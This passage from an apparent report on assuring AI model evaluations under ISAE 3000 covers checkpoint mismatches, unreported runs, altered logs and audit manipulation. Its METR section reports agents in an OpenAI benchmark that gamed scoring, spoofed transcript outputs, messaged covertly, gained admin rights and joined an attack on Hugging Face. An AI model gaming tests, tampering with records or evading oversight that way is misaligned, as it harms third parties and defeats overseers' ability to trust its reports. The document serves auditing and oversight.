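The insurer's firm still depended on the developer for the model, the settings and the records of real use. In an attestation engagement, the practitioner starts from the developer's own logs and scores. Both kinds of engagement therefore rely on auditee-generated evidence, that is, evidence that the party under examination produced or supplied.

| Evidence | What it can help to establish | How it can mislead |
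|---|---|---|
| Test logs and scores | What the model answered and how the developer graded it | The developer may have left out runs or changed entries |
| Access to the model | How the model behaves on requests the practitioner chooses | The checkpoint or settings may differ from those customers get |
| Documents on training, settings and policy | How the developer reached its figure | They may be out of date, or describe plans that staff did not follow |
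| Records of real use | How customers use the model and which failures the developer knows about | Monitoring misses cases |
| Written confirmations | What the developer is willing to sign | The person signing may be mistaken |
| Staff interviews | What happened during the test and which other records exist | The developer may choose who speaks |
| The model's stated reasoning | Why the model refused or complied | The text may leave out what actually drove the behaviour |

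Interviews are often the quickest way to find out which documents to request. An engineer may mention that the team abandoned a run after two days and started again, which the developer's report might leave out. The practitioner should choose whom to interview and then ask for any documents that come up, because people forget things and may be reluctant to embarrass their employer.

A model's chain of thought is unusual evidence because the model under examination produces it. It is most useful when the practitioner can compare it with what the model did next. Reasoning that contains nothing suspicious is only weak reassurance, because training can affect what a model writes. The practitioner should ask for the raw text, since some products show users only a summary.

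### What ISAE 3000 requires

Paragraph 50 of ISAE 3000 requires the practitioner to consider the relevance and reliability of information used as evidence. A complete, unedited log of 10,000 plain requests is reliable but irrelevant to a claim about disguised requests. If two sources conflict, or the practitioner doubts one, the practitioner must decide what further work would resolve the matter and consider what else it affects. For example, if checkpoint 7 now refuses every request it complied with in the log, the practitioner has to find out why, and whether the same fault undermines the developer's other figures.

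The explanatory material in the Financial Reporting Council's edition offers four generalisations about reliability, and warns that each has important exceptions:

- Evidence from outside the company is more reliable than evidence from inside it. A cloud provider's bill for the test is better evidence of its size than the developer's summary.
- Evidence from inside the company is more reliable when the controls over it work, for instance when the staff who run tests cannot edit the logs.
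- Evidence that the practitioner obtains directly is more reliable than evidence obtained by asking.
- Documents are more reliable than spoken accounts, particularly if someone wrote them at the time.

The third generalisation needs care when applied to AI models. A practitioner who sends requests to a model sees the answers directly, but if the weights are private, only the developer knows which checkpoint produced them.

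Quantity also can't make up for poor quality, so ten thousand transcripts from the wrong checkpoint are no better than ten. Agreement between different sources adds assurance, but a dashboard, a spreadsheet and a report that all draw on one log count as one source. Written confirmations from the developer are necessary but never sufficient alone, and a refusal to provide one is itself evidence.

For reasonable assurance, the practitioner must test the developer's controls if other procedures alone can't provide enough evidence. This will probably be common with AI models, because an outsider can't easily tell from a log whether somebody deleted a run. A practitioner who wants to rely on the developer's internal auditors must also evaluate those auditors' competence, methods and position in the company.

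### Is the tested model the one customers use?

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and heavily promoted its result on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. The site uses the votes to score each model, and Maverick ranked second. But The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the ranked model was an "experimental chat version", which gave longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons. The standard version later ranked 32nd. The two versions probably differed less in quality than in rank, since many models had almost the same score.

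Meta had acknowledged using the experimental version. LMArena, which ran the site, replied that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised for human preference. Yann LeCun, then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results were "fudged a little bit". According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, he said the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

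The error was to attach the experimental model's second-place result to a product that most customers would use in a different version. A practitioner would not have found this error by recounting the votes, because the votes were real and the model did come second.

For the invented developer, the practitioner can compare hashes. A hash is a short string that a program calculates from a file, and changing even one character of the file almost certainly changes the string. The practitioner calculates the hash of the weights in the test and watches staff calculate it again on servers that handle customers' requests. A mismatch needs explaining but may be innocent, because developers often compress a model's weights to run it more cheaply. A match shows only that the weights are the same, so the practitioner still has to compare the standing instructions and filters.

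The practitioner can also open an ordinary customer account and send the same requests to the tested version and the customers' version. Comparing compliance rates directly would take about 5,800 requests to each version for an 80% chance of telling a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.8%. Using borderline requests that the tested version answers about half the time is much quicker. If the customers' version answers 65% of them, sending 200 to each version would reveal the difference about 86% of the time. This would show that the two versions behave differently, but it would not measure how often either helps with crime.

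Even a perfect match stops being valid when the developer updates the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) recommends that audit findings state the assumptions they depend on and lapse automatically when those assumptions no longer hold. In the running example, the report could give the hash of checkpoint 7 and the date of the comparison.

### Did the developer report every run?

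Meta had also tried many models on Chatbot Arena before the release. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found 27 private Meta variants there in March 2025 and another 16 on the site's separate ranking for models that handle images. Providers could test variants anonymously and publish only the best score.

Choosing the best score inflates it even when all the variants are equally good. Each measured score differs from the true one by chance, and the typical size of that difference is the standard error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the highest of *M* scores exceeds the true score on average by this many standard errors:

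*M* ∫ *x* φ(*x*) Φ(*x*)<sup>*M* − 1</sup> d*x*

Here φ is the normal density and Φ(*x*) is the chance that a single error is below *x*. With *M* = 27, the result is about 2.0. The next table converts it into Arena points for standard errors of 11 and 5 points. The first matches the uncertainty in a small experiment by Singh and colleagues, and the second corresponds to a score based on more votes.

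| Equally good variants tested | Average excess of the best, in standard errors | Excess if the standard error is 11 points | Excess if it is 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 3 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 8 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 10 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 11 |

In that experiment, the researchers submitted two identical copies of a model without telling the site. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena's *Our response* points out that the confidence intervals overlap, so the gap is within normal statistical noise. That is correct, but this noise lets selection raise published scores, because a company that could publish either score would pick 1,069.

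The two sides disagree about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues report simulated gains of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from twenty in another. Arena objects that these gains depend on a spread between variants that the researchers chose arbitrarily. Its own estimate is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which agrees with the last row of the table. Neither side is neutral, since most of the lead researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the site, and Arena was defending its own ranking.

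Arena also argues that helping companies find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. This is reasonable when the variants differ in quality, but the winner's published score still includes some luck, which only fresh data can remove. If a provider had tested more than ten models in parallel, Arena said it would mark the released model's score as provisional until the model received another 2,000 votes after release.

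Choosing among versions could hide a breach of the hypothetical developer's limit, just as publishing the best of several runs would. Suppose the developer trains 27 versions that all comply with exactly 1% of requests, and tests each on its own random sample of 10,000. A count of 83 or fewer would normally support the claim that the rate is under 1%, with 95% confidence. The chance that at least one of the 27 versions gets such a count is about 72%. Testing the chosen version again on new requests would correct for this, because its count should then be about 100.

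Unreported runs can leave traces outside the log. Singh and colleagues found Meta's variants by collecting data from the Arena site, and developers have similar traces in their job schedules, billing records and test-run serial numbers. If 10,000 answers should have used about 3 million tokens and the server's records for those days show 9 million, the developer may have run the test three times or used the server for something else. The practitioner would therefore ask for a list of every job and account for each one.

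### Has anyone changed the records?

Most changes to a log are probably innocent. A script that removes duplicates might delete one of two identical answers to different requests, or someone might shorten long answers to save space. But a dishonest employee could replace embarrassing answers, and an AI agent with enough access to its own test environment might alter the log.

The easiest protection is to deposit a hash of the test log. When the test ends, and before anyone grades the answers, the developer calculates the hash and sends it to the practitioner. If the log later produces the same hash, nobody has changed it since the deposit. But the hash doesn't show that the log was accurate when deposited, because a developer could write a false log and deposit its hash.

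To detect an earlier alteration, the practitioner needs a second record that the same person could not easily have changed. This might be a cloud provider's count of requests, a monitoring log that another team keeps, or a rerun of some requests. They should also find out who had permission to edit the files and whether the system recorded their edits. If the original log no longer exists and nothing can replace it, the practitioner may lack enough evidence even though they have found no error. Under ISAE 3000, the accidental destruction of a necessary document may limit the engagement's scope.

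### Do the tests resemble real use?

An accurate log of the right model can still overstate or understate the risks customers will face. Tom's Guide reports that OpenAI's agents compromised computer infrastructure over 100 times less often when they ran in the setup that ChatGPT uses for customers. Test results from the other setup would have greatly overstated that risk. Evaluation awareness can lead tests to understate risk, if a model behaves better when it recognises a test.

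The mix of requests matters too, and the practitioner can estimate its effect. The insurer's firm measured a compliance rate of 0.45% on plain requests and 3.0% on disguised ones. If a share *s* of the harmful requests from real customers is disguised, the overall rate is

0.45% × (1 − *s*) + 3.0% × *s*

With one disguised request in ten, the rate is about 0.7%. It reaches the 1% limit when *s* is about 22%, before any allowance for sampling error. The practitioner therefore needs to know how common disguised requests are, but the evidence comes from the developer's monitoring. Monitoring is least likely to detect the best disguises, so the measured share is probably too low. The practitioner can have people read a random sample of conversations, including those the monitoring did not flag, but this raises privacy problems, and harmful requests may be so rare that the sample contains very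 few. It is safer to report the two rates separately, as the firm's table does, and to state the share of disguised requests at which the product would exceed the limit.

### Developers that adapt to the audit

A developer might also treat the practitioner differently from its customers. Researchers have studied this mostly in fairness audits of simpler programs, such as those that approve or reject loans. The auditor typically measures demographic parity by comparing the approval rates of two groups.

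*Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?* (Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2024) studies an audit in which the company tells the auditor what type of model it uses and answers the auditor's questions truthfully. After the audit, the company may switch to another model of the same type, as long as the new model gives the same answers to the questions already asked. The auditor tries to choose questions that leave the company as little room as possible to change the model's fairness.

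The researchers proved that no method of choosing questions does better than random sampling if the type of model is flexible enough to fit any pattern of answers. Suppose there are 10,000 possible applicants and the auditor asks about 500. A sufficiently flexible model could keep those 500 decisions and change any of the other 9,500, so the answers reveal nothing about the rest. A similar result holds for models that can reproduce any pattern with a limited number of errors. In experiments on common models for tabular data, the more flexible models were easier to manipulate.

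The proof covers models that give yes-or-no answers, so it doesn't transfer directly to language models. But language models are very flexible, and one of the proof's safeguards is weaker for them. An auditor can repeat an old question to a loan program and catch the company if the answer has changed, but a language model may answer a repeated question differently by chance.

*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) studies a company that cheats during the audit. Customers get the real model, while the auditor gets answers adjusted to look fair while differing as little as possible from the real ones. To catch this, the auditor collects cases with known correct answers and suspects cheating if the company gets too many of them wrong.

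The method fails if the company knows what the auditor expects, because it can then always find answers that are both fair and plausible. The auditor must therefore keep the cases private. Even then, if the correct answers are already nearly fair, the company has to change very little and will usually escape detection. Detection becomes almost certain when reaching fairness would take nearly as many changes as the auditor's tolerance allows. These results assume that an honest company never exceeds the tolerance and that the auditor has no reason to consider one plausible model more likely than another.

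An auditor can also compare two sources. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) describes checking some answers from a special audit interface against a second, imperfect source. The paper shows that with only one source, more questions never help once manipulation passes a certain level. In a test on a standard dataset, checking 127 of 750 answers against the second source detected manipulation 70% of the time.

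The invented developer could cheat by sending the practitioner's requests to a stricter model that refuses anything suspicious. If the test contained only harmful requests, the lower compliance rate would look like good behaviour. But a stricter model would probably also refuse innocent requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a program that has frozen. The practitioner could mix 200 of these into the test and send the same 200 through a customer account. If the tested model refused 40 and the customer account's model refused 10, the difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance. The developer must not be able to identify the customer account, or it could send those requests to the stricter model too.

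Companies have given outsiders inconsistent evidence before. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues mention two cases involving Meta. Data that the company shared with academics contained errors, and critics faulted a later study of Facebook's recommendation algorithm because the algorithm behaved differently before and during the research. Both cases would have affected a practitioner who relied on the data, though neither proves an intention to deceive.

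### What deeper access adds

Godinot and colleagues hoped their results would persuade people to give regulators more than the ability to ask questions. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) make a broader case for greater access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. With black-box access, an auditor can only send requests and read answers. White-box access adds the weights and internal calculations, which let the auditor build stronger attacks, study how the model reaches an answer, and retrain it to bring out hidden abilities. Access to information outside the model, such as training data, code and internal test results, helps the auditor decide what to look for. Casper, Ezell and colleagues conclude that auditors should disclose which kinds of access they had, because readers otherwise can't interpret the results.

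Brundage and colleagues, who include Casper, build on this with four AI Assurance Levels. These are separate from the reasonable and limited assurance of ISAE 3000 and depend partly on how far the auditor relies on what the company provides. The first level is the best current practice. Auditors could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth level, and the researchers consider the top two levels technically and organisationally infeasible for now. Since the report appeared in January 2026, METR and others have been able to work inside AI companies for longer periods, but the companies still redact or withhold some evidence.

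Even with deeper access, an auditor still relies on evidence from the developer, which supplies the weights, the training records and the staff. Deeper access does make deception harder, because the developer would have to keep many kinds of records consistent. It also increases the risk that the weights or other secrets leak, which is developers' main reasonable objection. Working on-site and in secure rooms reduces that risk, but makes the work slower and the team smaller.

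### Proofs from hardware and cryptography

Some researchers want to replace trust in the developer's account with technical proof. One method combines hardware attestation, the signed record of a machine's software, with secure hardware, a part of a chip designed to stop even the computer's owner from looking inside or altering it. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) describe how a developer could load its weights into this hardware while an auditor loads a private test. The hardware would run the test and release a signed result without showing the weights to the auditor or the test to the developer. They built a prototype using Llama 3.1 models.

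The signed result can show that a particular program ran a particular test on particular weights, both identified by their hashes, and produced, say, 40 compliances. That would settle whether the score was altered. It would show that customers get the same model only if the servers that handle their requests also produced signed records with the same weights hash. A developer could still run the environment 27 times and publish one result, unless the auditor supplied the key to the test only once or recorded every run.

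The method also requires suitable servers, and everyone has to trust the chip's manufacturer. The usual arrangement suits audits poorly because the developer may own the machine. Researchers with physical access to such chips have sometimes extracted their secret keys. Running the test in a data centre that neither party controls would reduce this risk.

A zero-knowledge proof uses mathematics instead of special hardware to prove that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The developer first publishes a commitment to its weights, which keeps them hidden but prevents the developer from swapping them later. For each request, the developer then produces a proof that the committed weights gave the stated answer. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) applies this to whole tests, so that anyone can check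 a model's published score while its weights stay private.

The main obstacle is the computing required. Sun, Li and Zhang (2024) report in *zkLLM* that their system could prove one run of a model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) in under 15 minutes. At 15 minutes each, 10,000 proofs would take one machine 104 days, and frontier models are much larger. A developer could instead prove a random sample of answers, provided the practitioner chose the sample after the developer had committed to all the answers.

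If the developer controls the random numbers used to sample the model's answers, it can try many and keep those that lead to refusals, and each proof will still be valid. The practitioner therefore has to supply the numbers, or take them from a public source, after the developer has committed to the weights. The proof must also cover the scoring program. If people grade the answers, the proof does not cover their judgement.

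| Method | What it proves | Main cost | What it leaves unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deposited hash | The log has not changed since the deposit | Almost none | That the log was accurate when the developer deposited the hash |
| Test in secure hardware | Stated code ran a stated test on stated weights and gave this result | Special servers, and trust in the chip and its maker | That customers get the same weights, or that there were no other runs |
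| Zero-knowledge proof | The committed weights gave these answers | Far more computing than the test itself | The same, and any grading done by people |

None of these methods can show whether 10,000 plain requests represent what customers will ask, or whether the rule for compliance is sensible. They would be most useful for the past result, where the main risks are altered records and testing the wrong checkpoint. A practitioner would still have to read answers and judge the sample.

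### METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI ran ExploitGym, a benchmark in which AI agents try to break into software through a specified weakness. Some of the tasks were impossible, and many agents looked for a way to cheat. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other, but the agents found they could leave messages in a shared store of software packages. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the benchmark's scoring worked.

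Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. Almost all their evidence came from the company: a copy of the message store, about 1,300 transcripts with raw chains of thought, and conversations with nine researchers. METR worked unpaid, as usual, but used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models.

METR could not query the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI said it had deactivated the model and restricted access to it after the incident. METR could therefore study what the agents had done but not test whether the model would do it again under other conditions.

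OpenAI first gave METR about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, a method that would overrepresent the attackers. METR pointed out the limits of this data. In response, OpenAI provided 1,196 more transcripts, some of which overlapped with the first set, using a simple search for agents that had used the message store. METR then picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had written each one. It concluded that the agents in its data had written well over 95% of the relevant messages, although gaps in individual transcripts reduced its coverage of their activity to a little over 90%.

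Tracing messages from the store to the transcripts is a good test of completeness because it starts from one set of records and looks for matches in another. Even if METR had traced all 100 messages, up to 3% of the total could have been missing from the transcripts (at 95% confidence). The test also could not find messages that agents had exchanged outside the store. OpenAI estimated that the store held at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages sent through its package system, but METR did not check that figure carefully.

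The agents made the alterations METR found, to fool the benchmark's scoring program. Some had learned to replace the command recorded in a transcript with a different one. In one case the transcript shows a command that should have printed "REAL", but the output reads "SPOOFTEST". METR found clear evidence of such substitutions, all small experiments, in at least 96 transcripts (about 7%). OpenAI confirmed that it had not redacted the transcripts, but this confirmation could not cover changes its agents had made without its knowledge. By 19 July, the agents had also obtained administrator rights over the system that held the messages. OpenAI made its copy the next day.

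METR relied on the agents' stated reasoning to infer their motives. The agents often wrote bluntly about deceiving the scoring program, and their actions matched what they wrote. They seemed uninterested in disguising their reasoning, which makes it more credible than reasoning written for an audience. Readers of the public report have less evidence to judge, because OpenAI limited METR to 30 direct quotations from the reasoning and METR paraphrased other passages.

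There was far too much text for three people to read, so METR had GPT-5.6 Sol analyse most of it. The same model accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack. Its analysis contained errors that METR did not notice for some time, and the model tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. METR noticed no deliberate deception but was not confident that it would have detected any. Paragraph 50 of ISAE 3000 would apply to such analysis as well as to the developer's records, so a practitioner would have to test the tool on transcripts that people had already read.

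OpenAI also set the scope of the investigation, which covered 26 June to 13 July and excluded earlier message boards in training, later break-ins to OpenAI's own systems, and the quality of its safeguards. METR did not examine how the behaviour arose. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigations to examine whether particular training runs caused the misbehaviour, work that could take weeks or months.

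METR's positive findings are much stronger than its negative ones. Tens of thousands of messages, many about the attack, are hard to explain otherwise, and OpenAI had little reason to invent evidence against itself. Hugging Face's account also matches METR's transcripts on when the attackers lost access. But METR's belief that no agent had erased its tracks by 13 July relies partly on the same transcripts that a successful agent would have changed. An assurance practitioner could give a conclusion on the number of agents that took part, with a stated allowance for missing records. They would need logs from a system that the agents could not reach to conclude that no agent had hidden its actions.

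## Deciding which assurance level the evidence supports and wording the conclusion

In both attestation and direct engagements, the assurance level that the evidence supports depends on how likely the practitioner was to catch a material error. A firm that thoroughly examines the developer's records in an attestation engagement may learn more than one that runs a small test of its own in a direct engagement.

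### How the two levels differ in practice

Suppose the scoring program in the running example missed 20 compliances among the 9,960 recorded refusals, so the published count of 40 is materially wrong. A practitioner who re-grades 300 refusals has about a 46% chance of drawing at least one of the 20. Re-grading about 1,385 raises the chance to 95%. The smaller sample might suit a limited assurance engagement, and the larger one a reasonable assurance engagement.

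The smaller sample is still useful. If the program had missed 60 compliances, enough to bring the total to the 1% limit, 300 re-grades would reveal at least one about 84% of the time.

These percentages cover only grading errors. According to the Malaysian Institute of Accountants edition of ISAE 3000, practitioners cannot ordinarily put a number on the level of assurance as a whole. No formula gives the chance that the developer left out a run or tested a different checkpoint.

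The type of work may differ too. In limited assurance, the practitioner can rely more on questioning staff and comparing totals. If the model complied with far fewer requests about hacking than its predecessor, the practitioner might ask the test team why and accept an answer that fits the other facts. For reasonable assurance, they would normally have to check that answer.

### When the practitioner must test controls

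In two situations, paragraph 48R of ISAE 3000 requires a practitioner giving reasonable assurance to obtain evidence that the relevant controls, such as a system that records every test run, actually worked:

- The practitioner's plan assumes that they work. For example, a practitioner who re-grades fewer answers because the developer's staff already regraded 500 has to test that regrading.
- Other procedures alone cannot provide enough evidence.

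The second situation is likely when only the developer could have produced the result. Suppose the invented developer let its model work alone on 500 software tasks for several days each, using a computing cluster for six weeks. It reports that the model tried to get round a security restriction in 3 of them. An outsider can't afford to repeat the test. The practitioner can read and re-grade all 500 transcripts, but can't tell from them whether there were originally 540 and the developer left some out.

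The practitioner therefore has to test the controls that would reveal a missing run, starting with their design. A job scheduler that gives every run a serial number would expose a deletion, whereas a spreadsheet that staff fill in afterwards might not. The practitioner then checks that the control exists. Asking staff is not enough, so they might watch a new job receive its number.

Finally, they test whether the control worked throughout the six weeks. They can trace every serial number to a transcript or a recorded reason for its absence. They can also inspect the list of people with permission to delete files as it stood on several dates during the test. Asking an engineer to try to delete a transcript today is less useful, because the developer may have tightened permissions since the test.

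Suppose the serial numbers run to 540, and the scheduler's records show that 28 of the 40 missing runs crashed within a minute. If nobody can explain the other 12, the number of attempts to get round the restriction could be from 3 to 15. The practitioner can't give reasonable assurance on the figure of 3 unless another record covers those 12 runs, such as a copy of the transcripts that a separate monitoring team kept.

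A control that leaves no record is very hard to test afterwards. A developer that wants assurance on an expensive run should therefore hire the practitioner before it starts. The practitioner can then observe the controls and collect a hash of the transcripts each day.

The rule also matters in direct engagements that use the developer's servers. The practitioner chooses the requests and grades the answers, but the developer's release system determines which checkpoint responds.

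Compact advises auditors to distinguish in their reports between procedures that support reasonable assurance, such as substantive testing (direct tests of the results), and those that support limited assurance, such as reviews of controls or documents. This is a sensible warning against relying on paperwork, but it does not fit paragraph 48R, which can require tests of controls for reasonable assurance. The same procedure can support either level, depending on the claim and what else the practitioner does.

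### Which evidence supports which claim

No standard ranks evidence about AI models by the assurance it can support. The table below is an inference from ISAE 3000 and the running example, and another practitioner could defend different entries. Each entry is the highest level the evidence could support if the practitioner otherwise had only the developer's written statements.

Two of the four kinds of claim appear in narrower forms. "The model will not help with fraud" becomes a claim about the number of harmful cases in real use during a past month. "The risk is very low" becomes a claim that staff followed the company's risk procedure. The original versions could not receive either level of assurance, because their subject matter or criteria are unsuitable.

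| Evidence | Past result | Rate under a stated protocol | Harmful cases in real use last month | Staff followed the risk procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written statements only | None: statements alone are never enough | None: same reason | None: same reason | None: same reason |
| Logs and records with untested controls | Limited: the figure matches the log, but runs may be missing | None: nothing confirms that the draw was random | None: the monitoring may have missed many cases | Limited: the records describe each step, but staff may have written them later |
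| Logs and records with tested controls | Reasonable, with enough re-grading | Reasonable, if the controls cover the draw and the checkpoint | Reasonable, if the practitioner also reads enough conversations | Reasonable: reliable dated records exist for each step |
| Untested logs, with part of the work repeated | Limited: a rerun can expose wrong settings but not missing runs | Limited: the repeated draw matches, but a small rerun is weak evidence about a rate | Limited: the practitioner's reading of a sample agrees, but some conversations may be missing | Limited: repeating a calculation does not prove when staff did it |
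| Practitioner's own tests through an interface | None: a new run gives a new count | Limited, if something besides the developer's word identifies the checkpoint | None: the tests do not include users' requests | None: the tests do not cover what staff did |
| Practitioner's own tests on a verified model | None: a new run gives a new count | Reasonable, with enough requests and careful grading | None: the tests do not include users' requests | None: the tests do not cover what staff did |

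The rows are ordered from evidence that depends most on trusting the developer to evidence that depends least on it, but the assurance level does not rise steadily. The practitioner's own tests on a verified model are the best evidence of how often a behaviour occurs, but they can't establish what happened in a run last month. Claims about past results, real use and risk procedures can't be assessed without the developer's records, so the assurance level usually depends on whether the practitioner has tested the controls over those records.

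An outside record, such as the cloud provider's count of requests, may show that a log is complete and make tests of controls unnecessary. A technical proof, such as a signed result from secure hardware, may do the same if it also covers the number of runs. A practitioner can also combine rows, for example by using untested logs for the past result and fresh tests for the rate.

Narrowing a claim can sometimes raise the level of assurance the evidence supports. A firm that can't identify the checkpoint behind an interface could still give reasonable assurance on the rate for "the model that answered at this address from 1 to 4 October". That might be enough for a customer who uses the same address, but it would be of little use to an insurer that needs to know about checkpoint 7.

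### Why limited assurance does not rescue a weak claim

ISAE 3000 doesn't allow a practitioner to switch from reasonable to limited assurance because of a lack of evidence. The parties may change the level if users' needs have changed or if someone misunderstood the purpose of the engagement, but the practitioner may not disregard evidence obtained before the change. For example, a firm that has found 25 missed compliances must still take them into account if its client now wants a lower level.

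The parties also can't avoid the problem by agreeing on limited assurance from the start. The practitioner must expect to obtain a level of assurance that is meaningful to users, and ISAE 3000 links what is meaningful to the consequences of a wrong conclusion. For a bank's customer service assistant, 300 re-grades and some interviews might be enough. If the claim is that a model gives no usable help with biological weapons, an error could be so serious that only reasonable assurance would be meaningful.

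Limited assurance also requires more work when something looks wrong. ISAE 3000 gives the example of a test that finds an error rate of 9% when the criteria permit 10%. The practitioner may need to do more because the result is so close to the limit. By the same reasoning, a developer that reports 90 compliances against a limit of 100 should expect more questions than one that reports 40. The practitioner must continue until they can conclude that a material misstatement is unlikely or determine that there is one.

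If they can't do either, there is a scope limitation, which means that the practitioner cannot obtain enough suitable evidence. It may result from an accident, from the timing of the engagement or from a restriction by the developer. The consequences are the same at both levels:

- If the possible effect is material but confined, the practitioner gives a qualified conclusion, which applies "except for" the affected part.
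- If the possible effect is material and pervasive, the practitioner disclaims, meaning that they state that they have no conclusion.
- The practitioner may withdraw if the law allows it.

Suppose the developer publishes a separate rate for each type of crime, and someone accidentally deletes the answers about hacking. The practitioner could probably give a conclusion that excludes the hacking rate and its effect on the total. If only a summary of the whole test survives, the practitioner would have to disclaim a conclusion or withdraw from the engagement. A customer could easily misread a disclaimer as a finding that the model behaves badly.

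If the client proposes a restriction in advance and the practitioner believes it would lead to a disclaimer, the practitioner must not accept the work as an assurance engagement unless the law requires it. The practitioner should therefore refuse a developer that offers written answers but no interviews and no access to the model or its logs.

### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues set out four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that differ in length, cost, evidence and what an audit could miss. They call their cost estimates very uncertain.

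| Level | Length and cost | What the auditor relies on | What the audit could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | The company's statements, largely at face value, plus tests through an interface | Gaps between documents and practice, undisclosed training runs, deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months at least; about $1 million or more | Mainly evidence the auditor gathers, including repeats of some internal tests | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample, sophisticated fraud |
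| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years; several million dollars a year | Full access to models and records, with continuous monitoring | Very sophisticated deception, compromised hardware |
| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Hardware checks, several independent teams and unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion |

The researchers recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. At AAL-2, the auditor would confirm that the examined model is the one in use and interview staff across several departments to compare policy with practice.

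"Limited assurance" means different things in AAL-1 and ISAE 3000. In ISAE 3000, the level applies to a conclusion about a particular piece of information. A firm that spent three weeks testing the controls over the developer's log and re-grading the answers in it could give reasonable assurance on the count of 40, while learning too little about the company to reach AAL-2. A firm could also spend a year inside the company and still be unable to give limited assurance on the claim that "the risk is very low", because there are no suitable criteria for judging it.

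An AAL-1 auditor also takes the company's statements largely at face value, whereas under ISAE 3000 such statements are never enough evidence on their own, even for limited assurance. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that AAL-1 engagements would not qualify as audits under some standards in other fields, but argue that they are better than self-assessment alone.

The example of an AAL-1 conclusion, in which the auditor reports that a three-week evaluation through an interface found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks, could easily confuse readers. It resembles a limited assurance conclusion, but an ISAE 3000 practitioner would first need definitions of "reliably" and "novel", and enough evidence to make the absence of a finding meaningful. A report should therefore name the scheme each time it gives a level. Giving a level under each scheme could be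 useful, since the AAL describes the auditor's access and the ISAE level describes confidence in a particular figure.

### Can testing support reasonable assurance about deployment?

One could object that no amount of testing supports reasonable assurance about how a model behaves in deployment, since users can send anything and the model may recognise that it is being tested. Compact says testing can't guarantee future behaviour and advises auditors to emphasise that their assurance is retrospective.

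The objection holds for a claim such as "the model will not help with fraud", but it is too broad if it rules out every claim about deployment. ISAE 3000 restricts conclusions about processes to the period the engagement covers. An accountant's report that a company's controls worked last year is useful to investors even though it gives no conclusion about next year.

One way the developer can narrow the claim is to restrict it to the test conditions. "Checkpoint 7 complies with fewer than 1% of the plain requests in this test set" can be true even if the model recognised every request as a test. But a bank reading the claim will probably take it as a prediction of how the model will behave with customers. If the practitioner has evidence that the model often recognises such tests, they should insist that the developer include this in the claim, because criteria that lead to a misleading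 result are unsuitable.

The developer could also restrict the claim to real use in a past period. Suppose customers had 50 million conversations with the model in September, and the practitioner reads 3,000 of them, chosen at random, and finds none in which the model helped with crime. If the practitioner would have recognised every case, then with 95% confidence the model helped with crime in fewer than 0.1% of the September conversations. Since these were real conversations, the model was much less likely to have treated them as tests. If the practitioner has also tested the controls that ensure the developer stored every conversation, reasonable assurance on the 0.1% figure is defensible.

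A rate of 0.1% across 50 million conversations would still mean 50,000 harmful ones. The evidence supports an upper limit on the rate but falls far short of showing that there were no harmful cases. It also reflects what customers happened to ask in September. If fraudsters discovered the model in October, the rate could rise without a change to the model's weights.

Narrowing the claim therefore works for users who care about a rate, such as an insurer setting a premium, but not where a single case would be a disaster, because no feasible sample could rule out one conversation in 50 million. A practitioner asked for assurance on a harmless-looking rate in that situation should consider whether the engagement has a rational purpose, which is a condition for accepting it.

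### Wording the conclusion for the running example

The drafts below cover all four combinations of engagement structure (attestation or direct) and assurance level (reasonable or limited). They are shortened, and a full report would describe the work in a section separate from the conclusion.

In a hypothetical attestation engagement for reasonable assurance, the practitioner tested the controls over the log, verified checkpoint 7, repeated the random draw and found no errors in about 1,385 re-graded refusals.

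> In our opinion, the developer's statement that checkpoint 7 complied with 40 of the 10,000 requests it received from 1 to 4 September 2026 is fair, in all material respects, under the published scoring rule. In our opinion, its estimate that, under the same conditions, the checkpoint complies with fewer than 1% of the requests in its bank is also fair, in all material respects.

In a limited assurance example, the practitioner recounted the log, re-graded 300 refusals without finding an error and questioned the test team. The conclusion leaves out the estimate for the bank because the practitioner did not check how the developer drew the sample.

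> We did not test the controls over the log, and we obtained substantially less assurance than a reasonable assurance engagement would have given. Based on the work described in this report, nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe that the developer's count of 40 compliances in 10,000 requests is materially misstated.

For reasonable assurance in a direct engagement, the insurer's firm verified the checkpoint, and two people graded every answer.

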